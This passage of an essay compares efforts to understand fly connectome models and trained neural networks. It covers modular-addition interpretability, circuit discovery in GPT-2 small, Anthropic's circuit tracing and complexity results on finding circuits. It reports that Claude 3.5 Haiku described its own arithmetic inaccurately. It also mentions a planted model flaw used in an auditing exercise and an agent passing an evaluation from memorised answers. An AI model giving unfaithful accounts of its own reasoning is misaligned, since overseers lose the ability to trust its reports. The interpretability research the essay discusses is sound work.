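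The team first prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, and a group of neurons that descend from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like that of living flies making similar turns. They then activated those neurons while the digital fly was walking forwards, and it turned. This second test reverses a lesion experiment by adding activity instead of removing it. Together the tests support the claim that these neurons steer the fly, though the team chose which behaviours to compare. Helen Yang, a neuroscientist who helped make the connectome used in the model, called the approach very promising and looked forward to trying the model once the team released it.

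### The digital sphinx

In early 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, and released a video of a simulated fly walking around a virtual world. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company had joined a fly connectome to existing models of the visual system and the body, using deep reinforcement learning that rewarded movements like those of a real fly. Eon had not published how it connected these parts.

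Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton, Elliott Abe, Hu and John Tuthill responded in *The digital sphinx* (2026) with a deliberately absurd model that put a worm's brain in a fly's body. The brain was a simulation of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, with connections that stayed fixed during training. The body was the simulated fly from *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025). The fly's sensory signals went into the worm's network, and a separate artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. Reinforcement learning adjusted this artificial network until the body reproduced the leg movements of real walking flies.

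The sphinx walked realistically, even though a worm has no legs and its connectome can't contain the fly's method of coordinating six of them. Brunton and colleagues attribute the walking to the trainable network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs. They suggest that the worm's neurons acted as a reservoir, a fixed network that turns its input into many different changing signals. A trainable network can combine enough varied signals into almost any output. If that is right, a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's.

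The model passes a check on its behaviour but does not explain either animal. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might also produce a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, saying that the simulation was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. But a viewer who saw only the video and heard that the brain came from a fly connectome might well conclude that the connectome explained the walking.

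The journal *eLife* published the paper in August 2026 with three reviews but no revisions in response to them. All three reviewers supported the warning but had doubts about the experiment. The first pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had not tested their own explanation, which they could have done by replacing the worm's connectome with a random network, shuffling its connections, or substituting a simpler system. The reviewer also noted that imitating a short stretch of behaviour may be easy, and that many earlier models of the worm had been "largely unsatisfying" for reasons the paper should have discussed.

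The other two reviewers questioned whether the worm's connectome was irrelevant. Worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the training might have adapted a rhythm already present in the worm's circuits to the fly's legs. The third reviewer suspected that the worm's network would do less well at behaviour such as steering by sight. These objections limit what the sphinx shows about worm circuits, but they don't undermine its main result. Even if the worm's network supplied a useful rhythm, realistic walking was no evidence that the model worked like a fly.

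The third reviewer also asked how Brunton and colleagues would have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had not designed it to be. One method is to shuffle the wiring. If the shuffled network produces walking just as well, the original wiring explains nothing about the walking. Another is to compare the activity of individual neurons with recordings, a test the visual model passed. This test cannot compare the sphinx with the fly, because the sphinx's 302 neurons have no counterparts in the fly's brain.

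### How brains differ from artificial networks as objects of study

The connectomes give no evidence for or against the level claim, because there is no measure of the effort of producing a nervous system to compare with the effort of explaining it. Brains first evolved around half a billion years ago through natural selection, which can't be measured in computing time or labour. A laboratory can breed a new fly at almost no cost, but this only copies an existing design. Explaining a nervous system would therefore seem easy if compared with evolving one and extremely laborious if compared with breeding a fly.

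Biologists also have to work for things that anyone with an artificial network already has. The network's file gives the exact strength and sign of every connection. An analyst can run the network again on the same input, record every unit, change one connection, and restore it. To map a fly's brain, biologists have to kill the fly and slice the brain, so they usually compare its wiring with activity recorded from other flies. Januszewski and Jain mention a preliminary dataset that combines wiring and activity from a single larval zebrafish, an animal transparent enough for researchers to observe its neurons' activity before mapping them.

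The slow progress on the worm is therefore weak evidence that AI systems of similar size would be hard to explain. Much of the difficulty lies in measuring properties that a connectome omits, and analysts of artificial networks don't have that problem. In both cases, though, researchers with every measurement would still have to find the parts and processes that matter among a large number of connections.

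In one respect, the fly is easier to study than an artificial network, because flies of the same species have largely the same types of neuron in the same places. An explanation of one fly therefore usually applies to the next. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 per cent of the male's neurons to cell types in earlier maps, most of them made from other animals. Biologists have also bred flies in which they can switch particular cell types on or off, and thousands of experiments can build on the same catalogue of cells. By contrast, the explanation of the robot controller C1 did not apply to C2.

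## Reverse-engineering trained neural networks

Artificial neural networks are hard to explain even though analysts can read and change everything inside them, which suggests that measurement is not the main obstacle to understanding. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have worked on this for several years, and one of their clearest successes is explaining how a small network adds two numbers.

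### A network that adds by rotation

The task is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that networks could memorise their training examples and only later learn to answer unseen sums. They called this late success "grokking". According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), one network was still failing on unseen sums when the person training it went on holiday and forgot to stop it. When the team looked again, it was answering them correctly. The researchers did not explain what the network had learned.

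In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a simpler network to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with totals wrapping around to 0 at 113. The network was a small transformer, the type used in language models. It converts each number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, combine the two lists. A layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and the network then scores each of the 113 possible answers. These dimensions imply about 226,000 adjustable weights. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

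The method it learned is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, use the sum 10 + 3. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 becomes an angle of 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle: 0.5 and −0.866 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

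sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1 on the clock. The network then scores each candidate answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and this position. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, which is too close to the right answer's score of 1 for a reliable choice. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn beyond the last. An answer that is too high by 8 is therefore 112/113 of a turn beyond the right answer, almost a full turn, and scores 0.998. On the circle with frequency 35, the same answer falls nearly opposite the right one and scores −0.990.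 If all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the right answer scores 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. A formula with only the five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Deleting any of the five from the output made performance fall sharply, while deleting everything else reduced the error by 70 per cent, presumably because the rest was noise. They also used the account to study changes during training that nobody could see from the test results. The five-circle method had formed gradually, long before the network's answers to unseen sums improved, and the sudden improvement came when training removed the leftover memorised answers.

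### Minutes of training

Such a network is quick to train and easy to check. *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, a page for a copy of the network on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a training time of about two minutes on a graphics processor. A computer can check the network by trying all 12,769 sums.

Nobody published the hours spent on the explanation. Nanda, who did most of the work, described it to the podcast AXRP (2023) as "painstaking and high effort", and four other people contributed. Even a single eight-hour day would have been 240 times as long as the training. The level claim therefore holds for this network, even though it is about as favourable a case as an analyst could want, with one exactly defined task, a tiny network and complete access.

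Some details remained unexplained. In the original write-up, Lieberum and Nanda said they did not know why the network prepared six frequencies but its neurons used only five. A bigger gap was that Nanda and colleagues could describe the inputs and outputs of the layer of 512 neurons, but not how the neurons turned one into the other.

### One task, several algorithms

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to do the same task, with 59 numbers, and changed the attention heads so that they always gave the two inputs equal weight. These networks instead average the two points on the circle, which gives the point halfway between them. For 10 and 3 on the ordinary clock, the halfway point lies in the direction of 15°, half the angle of the right answer. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its halfway point on the same line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum by finding the line.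 Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices. It fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 10 and 4, whose halfway point is the centre. The networks compensate by using several circles. Accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

After Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, but the earlier clock formula still explained about 75 per cent. An analyst who knew only the clock formula might have accepted it as mostly correct and attributed the rest to noise.

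Ziming Liu, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that about 40 per cent of the algorithms their networks learned were versions of the clock or the pizza. The team could not decipher the rest. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both implement a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, an analyst would not have to start over with each variant.

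The layer of neurons was still a black box until Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained it for pizza networks, nearly two years after the first paper. They found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve, as a student does by filling it with narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The exact area is

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), for φ from −π to π

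where *a* and *b* are the inputs, *c* is a candidate answer, *k* sets the frequency, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct sum, which is what the network needs. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 150 more networks, so the effort of finding it did not have to be repeated for each.

They also proposed measuring understanding by how much computation it takes to verify what the layer does on every input. Without an explanation, a computer has to run the whole layer on every input, but their explanation lets it calculate an upper limit on the layer's error by going through the weights once. For a network of the size that Nanda and colleagues studied, that takes roughly 78,000 steps instead of 837 million, ignoring constant factors. Faster checking partly offsets the effort of understanding the layer, though brute-force checking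 was already practical for a network this small.

Multiplication took longer to explain. Networks trained to multiply on the clock had seemed to use every frequency at once, so earlier researchers concluded that the networks' method was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the analysts had been labelling the numbers in an unhelpful order. On a clock with seven numbers, for example, 3² = 2 and 3³ = 6, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. If each number is labelled by its power of 3, multiplying means adding the labels, and the clock algorithm reappears. As with the microprocessor, the measurements were already available, but analysts lacked the right concept.

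Analysts can also go wrong on tasks this small. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's two contradictory explanations concern networks that combine permutations, or reorderings, of a set of objects. Nanda, who was involved in the first explanation, said in a 2023 interview (The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*) that a fairly compelling rebuttal had appeared and that his team might have misunderstood the algorithm. Wu and colleagues (2024) later found that neither explanation was enough to prove anything useful about the networks' accuracy. Using their own explanation, they proved accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained.

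### Finding circuits by hand

Language models do many things at once, so researchers usually pick one behaviour and look for the network circuit that produces it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose a small grammatical task in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives a typical example: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". The model gets about 80 per cent of such sentences right.

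The basic technique is activation patching, in which the researchers run the model on one sentence, replace one component's output with its output on a different sentence, and see whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues repeated this, following the effects backwards from the answer, and assembled a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the "name movers" then copy the remaining name to the output.

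Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness by replacing the output of every other head with an average value. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. They also checked whether any heads in the circuit were unnecessary and whether any outside it were missing. These tests mostly supported the explanation but revealed gaps. For instance, when the researchers disabled the name movers, other heads took over the copying, which can hide the effect of disabling a head.

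The 87 per cent applies to one kind of sentence. Wang and colleagues believed theirs was the largest attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model, and it left nearly everything else that GPT-2 small can do unexplained. Developers get all of a model's behaviours by paying to train it once, while analysts working this way must pay to explain each behaviour separately. Explaining one behaviour of a large model usually costs much less than training the model, so the level claim depends on how many behaviours someone needs to have explained.

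### Automating the search

Much of the work on GPT-2 small consisted of patching one component after another, which a computer can do. Conmy and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that starts with all the connections between a model's components and removes those that hardly affect the behaviour being studied. They tested it on a task in which GPT-2 small completes a phrase such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year. The program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

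Testing connections one at a time is slow in larger models, so later methods estimate all the effects together from the model's gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each component. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method that replaces interventions with regression. It records the components' activity on many sentences and finds a small set of earlier components that predicts each later one.

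The cost of the regression grows as

*M* × *L*(*L* − 1) × *d*² / (2√ε)

where *M* is the number of sentences, *L* is the number of places in the model where the analyst records activity, *d* is the number of values recorded at each place, and ε is the error allowed in the solution. The leading gradient method, EAP-ig, instead adds a cost that grows as

12*MSnd*²(2 + *f*) + 12*MSn*²*d* + *MLd*

where *S* is the number of blocks in the model, *n* is the length of a sentence in tokens (words or pieces of words), and *f* describes the width of the neuron layers. Only the second formula contains *n*, because EAP-ig has to run the model again over every token. In GPT-2 small, *S* is 12 and *f* is 4. If the analyst records at 24 places and sets ε to 0.0001, CircuitLasso should be cheaper for sentences longer than about 32 tokens.

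Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on networks with known circuits, which serve the same purpose as Jonas and Kording's microprocessor. Over 17 tasks, CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds on average, compared with 49.1 for EAP-ig. It got an average of 3.16 connections wrong per circuit, compared with 2.98 for EAP-ig. Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missed connections.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the neurons' activity as a much larger set of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Yin and colleagues searched for features related to gender in models that were supposed to infer people's professions from short biographies. The search selected 41 features in 36.5 seconds in a model with 70 million parameters, and 59 features in 107.4 seconds in one with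 9 billion. The second model is about 130 times as large, but the search took only about three times as long.

For this one behaviour, the time needed to find the relevant parts rose far more slowly than the size of the model. That is evidence against the growth claim, but it covers only part of the work of understanding a model. The times exclude training the autoencoders and the time people spent interpreting the features. The search also covered only one layer of each model. Larger models have more behaviours to explain, which a test of one behaviour can't measure.

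Like Granger causality on the microprocessor, CircuitLasso can produce links that reflect correlation rather than influence. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues attribute this to a coincidence in the training text and warn against treating link strengths as exact causal effects.

### Tracing single prompts

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, examines how a model responds to a single prompt. The researchers train a substitute for the model's neuron layers, built from features that people can more easily interpret. They run the prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and draw the result as a graph. A program then prunes the graph, and a person reads what is left, groups related features and proposes an explanation. To test it, the researchers suppress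 or swap features in the original model and see whether the answer changes as expected.

In one example, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59. The graph had two main paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer, while the other computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. This description would have misled anyone who relied on it instead of tracing the computation.

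The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person more than a year and a half of work, and most of the explanations would presumably be unsatisfying.

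This is one of the few published figures for how much human time an explanation takes. The model answers such a prompt in seconds, so explaining an answer takes thousands of times as long as producing it.

### How to tell whether an explanation is right

Automation can reduce the work of producing explanations, but it is useful only if someone can tell the good ones from the bad. Faithfulness tests, like lesion experiments, can show which components matter without showing what they do. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that in many studies researchers stop once they have located a component with a causal effect. They cite research on how language models recall facts. Analysts had traced certain facts to particular layers, but experiments showed that a fact's location was a poor guide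 to where editing it would work.

The circuit itself can depend on choices made by the analyst. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, notes that circuits found by automated methods may change considerably with the measure of performance and the cut-off for keeping a connection. (Searching for the smallest adequate circuit exactly is computationally intractable, so all practical methods are approximations.) Sun therefore gave every connection a score instead of keeping or discarding it:

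importance of a connection = average error without it − average error with it

Sun calculated these scores for Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with more than 79,000 connections between components, on 64 kinds of addition problem that differed in how many digits each number had, from one to eight. No two kinds had identical rankings of connections. With a loose standard of similarity, all 64 seemed to share one circuit. With a stricter standard they fell into about five groups, and as the standard approached perfect agreement, each kind had its own circuit. Which circuit the model uses for addition therefore depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same.

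Problems with a longer first number mostly fell into a different group from problems with a longer second number, which suggested that the model had not learned that order doesn't matter in addition. As predicted, its accuracy varied with the order of the numbers, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

Researchers can also use prediction to grade explanations written by AI. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read samples of text that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and describe in a sentence what the neuron responded to. Another AI model used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the actual activity. They did this for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3 per cent, scored 0.8 or higher. The procedure needs almost no human labour, and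 it penalises vague descriptions. But it tests only whether a description predicts when a neuron is active, so a description could score well and reveal nothing about what the neuron does to the model's output.

More recent systems let AI agents plan and run the experiments themselves, which makes grading harder. The obvious test is to ask an agent to explain a circuit that people have already worked out, but an agent that read the answer during training can explain the circuit correctly without learning anything from its experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which Claude identifies the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for names, cites Wang and colleagues, and lists the classes of heads. Lindsay had warned that human researchers who know the right answer may credit their method for finding it, and AI agents now have the same problem with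 every famous circuit. Networks with newly planted circuits avoid this problem, but they are simpler than the models people most want explained.

### Can explanation keep up?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for optimism in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He expected a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of AI models, which he thought interpretability could win with enough investment. His company aimed to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Amodei argued that progress had accelerated and that AI could take over much of the labour, as it already did in labelling features. He described an exercise in which one team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model and others had to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

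The essay also reports that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent. More efficient methods such as CircuitLasso support his view that automation can speed up the search for relevant parts. There is less evidence that AI can do the remaining work of deciding what the parts mean and proving the explanation right. However, Amodei is aiming for less than full understanding, because researchers can find a fault in a model without explaining the rest of it.

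Others doubt that detailed reverse-engineering will ever cover a large model. Vilas and colleagues point out that researchers start with small problems in small networks because their tools work there, then assume without a guarantee that the same methods will extend to large ones. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that a model whose weights fill terabytes may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Nanda himself told The Inside View in 2023 that the ambitious version of the project might be impossible. By 2025, when he was leading interpretability research at Google DeepMind, he had moved away from hoping to reverse-engineer models completely.

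The strongest evidence for these doubts is how much effort the small networks took. Specialists needed almost two years to fill the main gap in the explanation of a network that adds, and they never deciphered many similar networks. But much of that effort went into ideas that others could reuse. The clock algorithm helped to explain the pizza algorithm, and both helped to explain multiplication. If large models rely on a limited number of such mechanisms, explaining each one should take less effort as researchers catalogue more of them, but nobody yet knows how many there are.

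In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Konrad Kording, one of the researchers who studied the microprocessor, and Timothy Lillicrap observed that a programmer can write a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. The trained network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about how thousands of kinds of object look. The visual world has no short description, so there is no reason to expect the weights to have one. They concluded that people should seek to understand the network's architecture, objective, learning rule and training data instead of the weights, because all four are far simpler than the trained network. They suspected that the same is true of brains.

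On this view, the effort needed to understand a network need not grow with its number of weights, since the same 100 lines of code can train a small network or a huge one. The adding network fits this argument. Its 226,000 weights can be described by a few trigonometric formulas and five frequencies because its task also has a short description, whereas a model trained on a large part of the internet has no such simple task.

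However, a network's training recipe often doesn't predict what analysts want to know. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on the same data for the same objective, and small changes in the design or the random starting weights decided whether they learned the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or something nobody could decipher. Similarly, someone had to test the trained Gemma-2-2b to find out that it adds less accurately when the longer number comes second, because this couldn't be learned from its recipe.

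## Theorems on how hard explanation can be

Explaining small networks may have taken so long because the methods are new. If so, better methods should make it faster. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Its theorems can set limits on every possible method, including those not yet invented.

### Finding, checking and NP-hardness

Suppose someone has a list showing which of 100 people know each other, and wants to find ten who all know one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Finding a group can take far more work, because there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten people. Clever methods skip most of these, but no known method stays fast on every list as the lists and groups get larger.

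A method counts as fast here if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 1.27 × 10³⁰. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can confirm a "yes" by checking a proposed solution, as with the ten acquaintances. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP, such as the acquaintance problem, is called NP-complete. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems. This conjecture is written P ≠ NP, and hardness results about explanation depend on it or on similar conjectures.

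NP-hardness describes the worst case. It rules out a method that is fast on every list, but most lists that arise in practice may be easy. For example, if the 100 people come from ten families of ten and know only their relatives, anyone can find a group in moments.

The gap between finding and checking is a reason to expect that checking a design will often take less work than producing it. But we can't use it to estimate how much work understanding the design will take, because someone can look up all 45 pairs and still not know why the ten people know one another.

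### Hard and easy questions about a network's parts

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) turned several steps in explaining a network into exact problems of this kind. They studied multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. Transformers contain these networks.

The central problem is to find a "sufficient circuit", a set of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. In the local version, the outputs have to match on one given input. This version is NP-complete. The proof turns the acquaintance problem, which asks whether a group contains ten people who all know one another, into a network. One input neuron switches on a neuron for each person. Each pair of acquaintances has a neuron that fires only if both people's neurons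 fire, and the output neuron fires if at least 45 pair neurons fire. A sufficient circuit of at most 57 neurons must contain the input, the output and at least 45 pair neurons, which leaves room for at most ten people. Ten people can supply 45 pairs only if they all know one another. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also solve the acquaintance problem.

In the global version, the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, so even checking a proposed circuit is now hard. Fifty on-or-off inputs have about 10¹⁵ combinations, and trying them all at a microsecond each would take about 36 years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the global version is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be harder than NP, and they think this difference partly explains why some circuits seem faithful on test data and then fail on other inputs.

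Three more of their problems correspond to experiments that analysts already perform, and all are NP-hard:

- Find the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output, as in a lesion experiment. Clamping the neurons to a fixed value instead is just as hard.
- Find the smallest set for which activation patching from a second input gives the network the output for that input.
- Find the smallest set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit.

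A hard problem can become manageable if the difficulty comes from something that stays small in practice. For example, an analyst may want to know whether a behaviour survives the removal of any combination of neurons from a chosen set of 20. There are about a million combinations to test, and a larger network makes each test slower but doesn't add more tests. Finding a sufficient circuit, however, remains hard even when the requested circuit is small and the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small connection strengths.

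Finding an approximate answer is also hard in general. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or as close to it in percentage terms as the analyst likes. The problem remains hard even if the method may make random choices or be wrong in a small number of cases.

Some questions do have fast answers. For example, an analyst can find which neurons respond strongly to every input in one set and weakly to every input in another just by running the network and reading off the activity. But the answer may reveal little about the mechanism. A similar search for transistors tuned to brightness in the microprocessor picked out parts with no direct role in setting the brightness.

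### Searching among 100 components

A network with 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, subsets. If testing one subset takes a microsecond, testing them all takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. An analyst can instead try removing each component once, in turn, and put it back only if the behaviour fails without it. This takes 100 tests, or a ten-thousandth of a second. Every component that remains was needed at the time it was tested.

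That set need not be the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example whose output is *a* − *b* + *c*, where all three components pass on the same input, a number between 0 and 1. An input of 1 gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Without *a* the output is 0, without *b* it is 2, and without *c* it is 0, so the analyst keeps all three. But removing *a* and *b* together leaves the output at 1, so *c* alone is enough.

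Fewer tests give a weaker guarantee. The analyst can put the 100 components in order and remove the first 50, then remove 25 more if the behaviour survives or restore 25 if it fails. After about seven tests, each halving the range, the analyst has a working circuit with at least one indispensable component, though all the others may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit "quasi-minimal". They argue that the program by Conmy and colleagues, which removes connections one at a time, gets interesting results partly because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

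More tests don't always give a much stronger guarantee. Going through the components repeatedly until no single one can be removed takes up to 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 tests, and would still keep *a*, *b* and *c*. Hadad and colleagues proved that a single pass leaves no removable component or group of components, provided that adding components to a working circuit never stops it from working. The three-component example breaks this condition, since *c* works alone but *a* and *c* together give 2. They also found a way of testing circuits that satisfies the condition under certain assumptions. Even when the condition holds, a smaller circuit made of different components may exist.

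A microsecond per test is also too low an estimate if the analyst wants proof. Hadad and colleagues compared two ways of testing circuits in image classifiers. The first tried each circuit on sample images. The second used a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. It proved that the circuit's output stayed close to the network's under every slight alteration of those images. For a classifier of small colour photographs, finding a circuit took 0.23 seconds on average with samples and 2,971 seconds with proofs, about 13,000 times as long. The circuits were of similar size, averaging 16 and 19 components, but only 46.5 per cent of those found by sampling stayed close to the network throughout the range. For a classifier of handwritten digits, only 19.2 per cent did.

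The extra computing therefore produced something that the quick method usually did not. However, the proofs cover only slight changes to particular images, and current verifiers can't handle the most advanced models.

### How the difficulty depends on the model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared three kinds of yes-or-no classifier: decision diagrams, linear models and multilayer perceptrons. Decision diagrams, which include decision trees, follow a path of questions to an answer. Linear models add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The paper's questions about explanation concern the inputs behind a decision, not the model's internal parts.

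| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most *k* inputs alter the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do some *k* of the inputs settle the decision by themselves? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this proposed set of inputs settle the decision? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

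(#P-complete problems are the counting equivalent of NP-complete ones. In a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample is enough for a "no", but a "yes" means ruling out all of them.)

The second question is easy for a linear model. Suppose a lender's model gives 5 points for a job, 3 for savings and 2 for owning a home, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant with all three scores 10. To find the fewest facts that guarantee approval, we can add them up from the most points to the least until we reach 6. The job gives only 5, but the job and savings together give 8, so two facts are enough. This works because each fact adds the same number of points whatever the others are. In a multilayer network, the effect of one input can depend on all the rest.

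These results fit the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they don't rank trees against linear models. Barceló and colleagues also found that, if a further conjecture holds and the weights have limited precision, the first question in the table is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. They caution that they measured the difficulty for a computer, whereas most definitions of interpretability refer to people. A computer can quickly answer questions about a decision tree with a million branches, but nobody could understand the whole tree.

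Knowing a model's structure can make a hard check practical. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proved that it is coNP-complete to check whether a system described by a compact logic circuit can do without one of its inputs. In one example, a digit classifier reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 test inputs, but 15 are needed to do so on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs.

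Simas established this without trying 4.3 billion inputs, because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree gives one prediction for a range of values in each block. Dropping a block changes some prediction if two leaves with different predictions overlap on all the remaining blocks, so comparing pairs of leaves is enough. This shortcut depends on a suitable structure, and finding one takes additional work when a system has no obvious structure.

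### From worst cases to trained networks

The network that encodes the acquaintance list proves that hard cases exist, but nobody would train such a network, so it does not show that hard cases are common among trained ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, such as many circuits that produce the same behaviour. Having many such circuits would help a search find one of them, but would leave the analyst with rival explanations.

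Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against such a helpful structure, because practical methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or unnecessarily large. This evidence seems weak, since a better method might succeed on the same networks. They also point out that an analyst can translate any NP-complete problem into a question of whether a logical formula can be true, and existing programs solve many such problems well in practice. An analyst can use this approach on the local version of the sufficient-circuit problem, but not on the global version.

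Training a neural network is itself NP-hard in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three neurons can fit a given set of examples. Engineers nevertheless routinely train networks with billions of connections, so worst-case hardness alone cannot show that people will be unable to explain networks. Because production and explanation are both hard in the worst case, worst-case hardness also can't establish the growth claim, which compares two rates of growth.

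Still, success in training gives only limited grounds for optimism about explanation. An engineer can accept any network that scores well, and can try a larger one if training fails, whereas an analyst has to explain the network that training produced. The analyst can choose an easier question, however, and explaining a network often does not require finding its smallest sufficient circuit. Nanda and colleagues explained how a network adds by recognising trigonometric functions in its activity, without first finding that circuit.

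If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest sufficient circuit in every network. Measurements are needed to tell whether the effort of explaining trained networks grows faster than the effort of training them.

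## AI-written mathematical proofs

A computer can completely check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, even when the theorem covers infinitely many cases. By contrast, proving that part of a neural network behaves like the whole network on every input can take an impractical amount of computing, even for a small network. In 2026 AI systems produced many formal proofs that no person had read. Mathematicians could quickly establish that a theorem was true while having little idea why.

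### What Lean checks and what people must check

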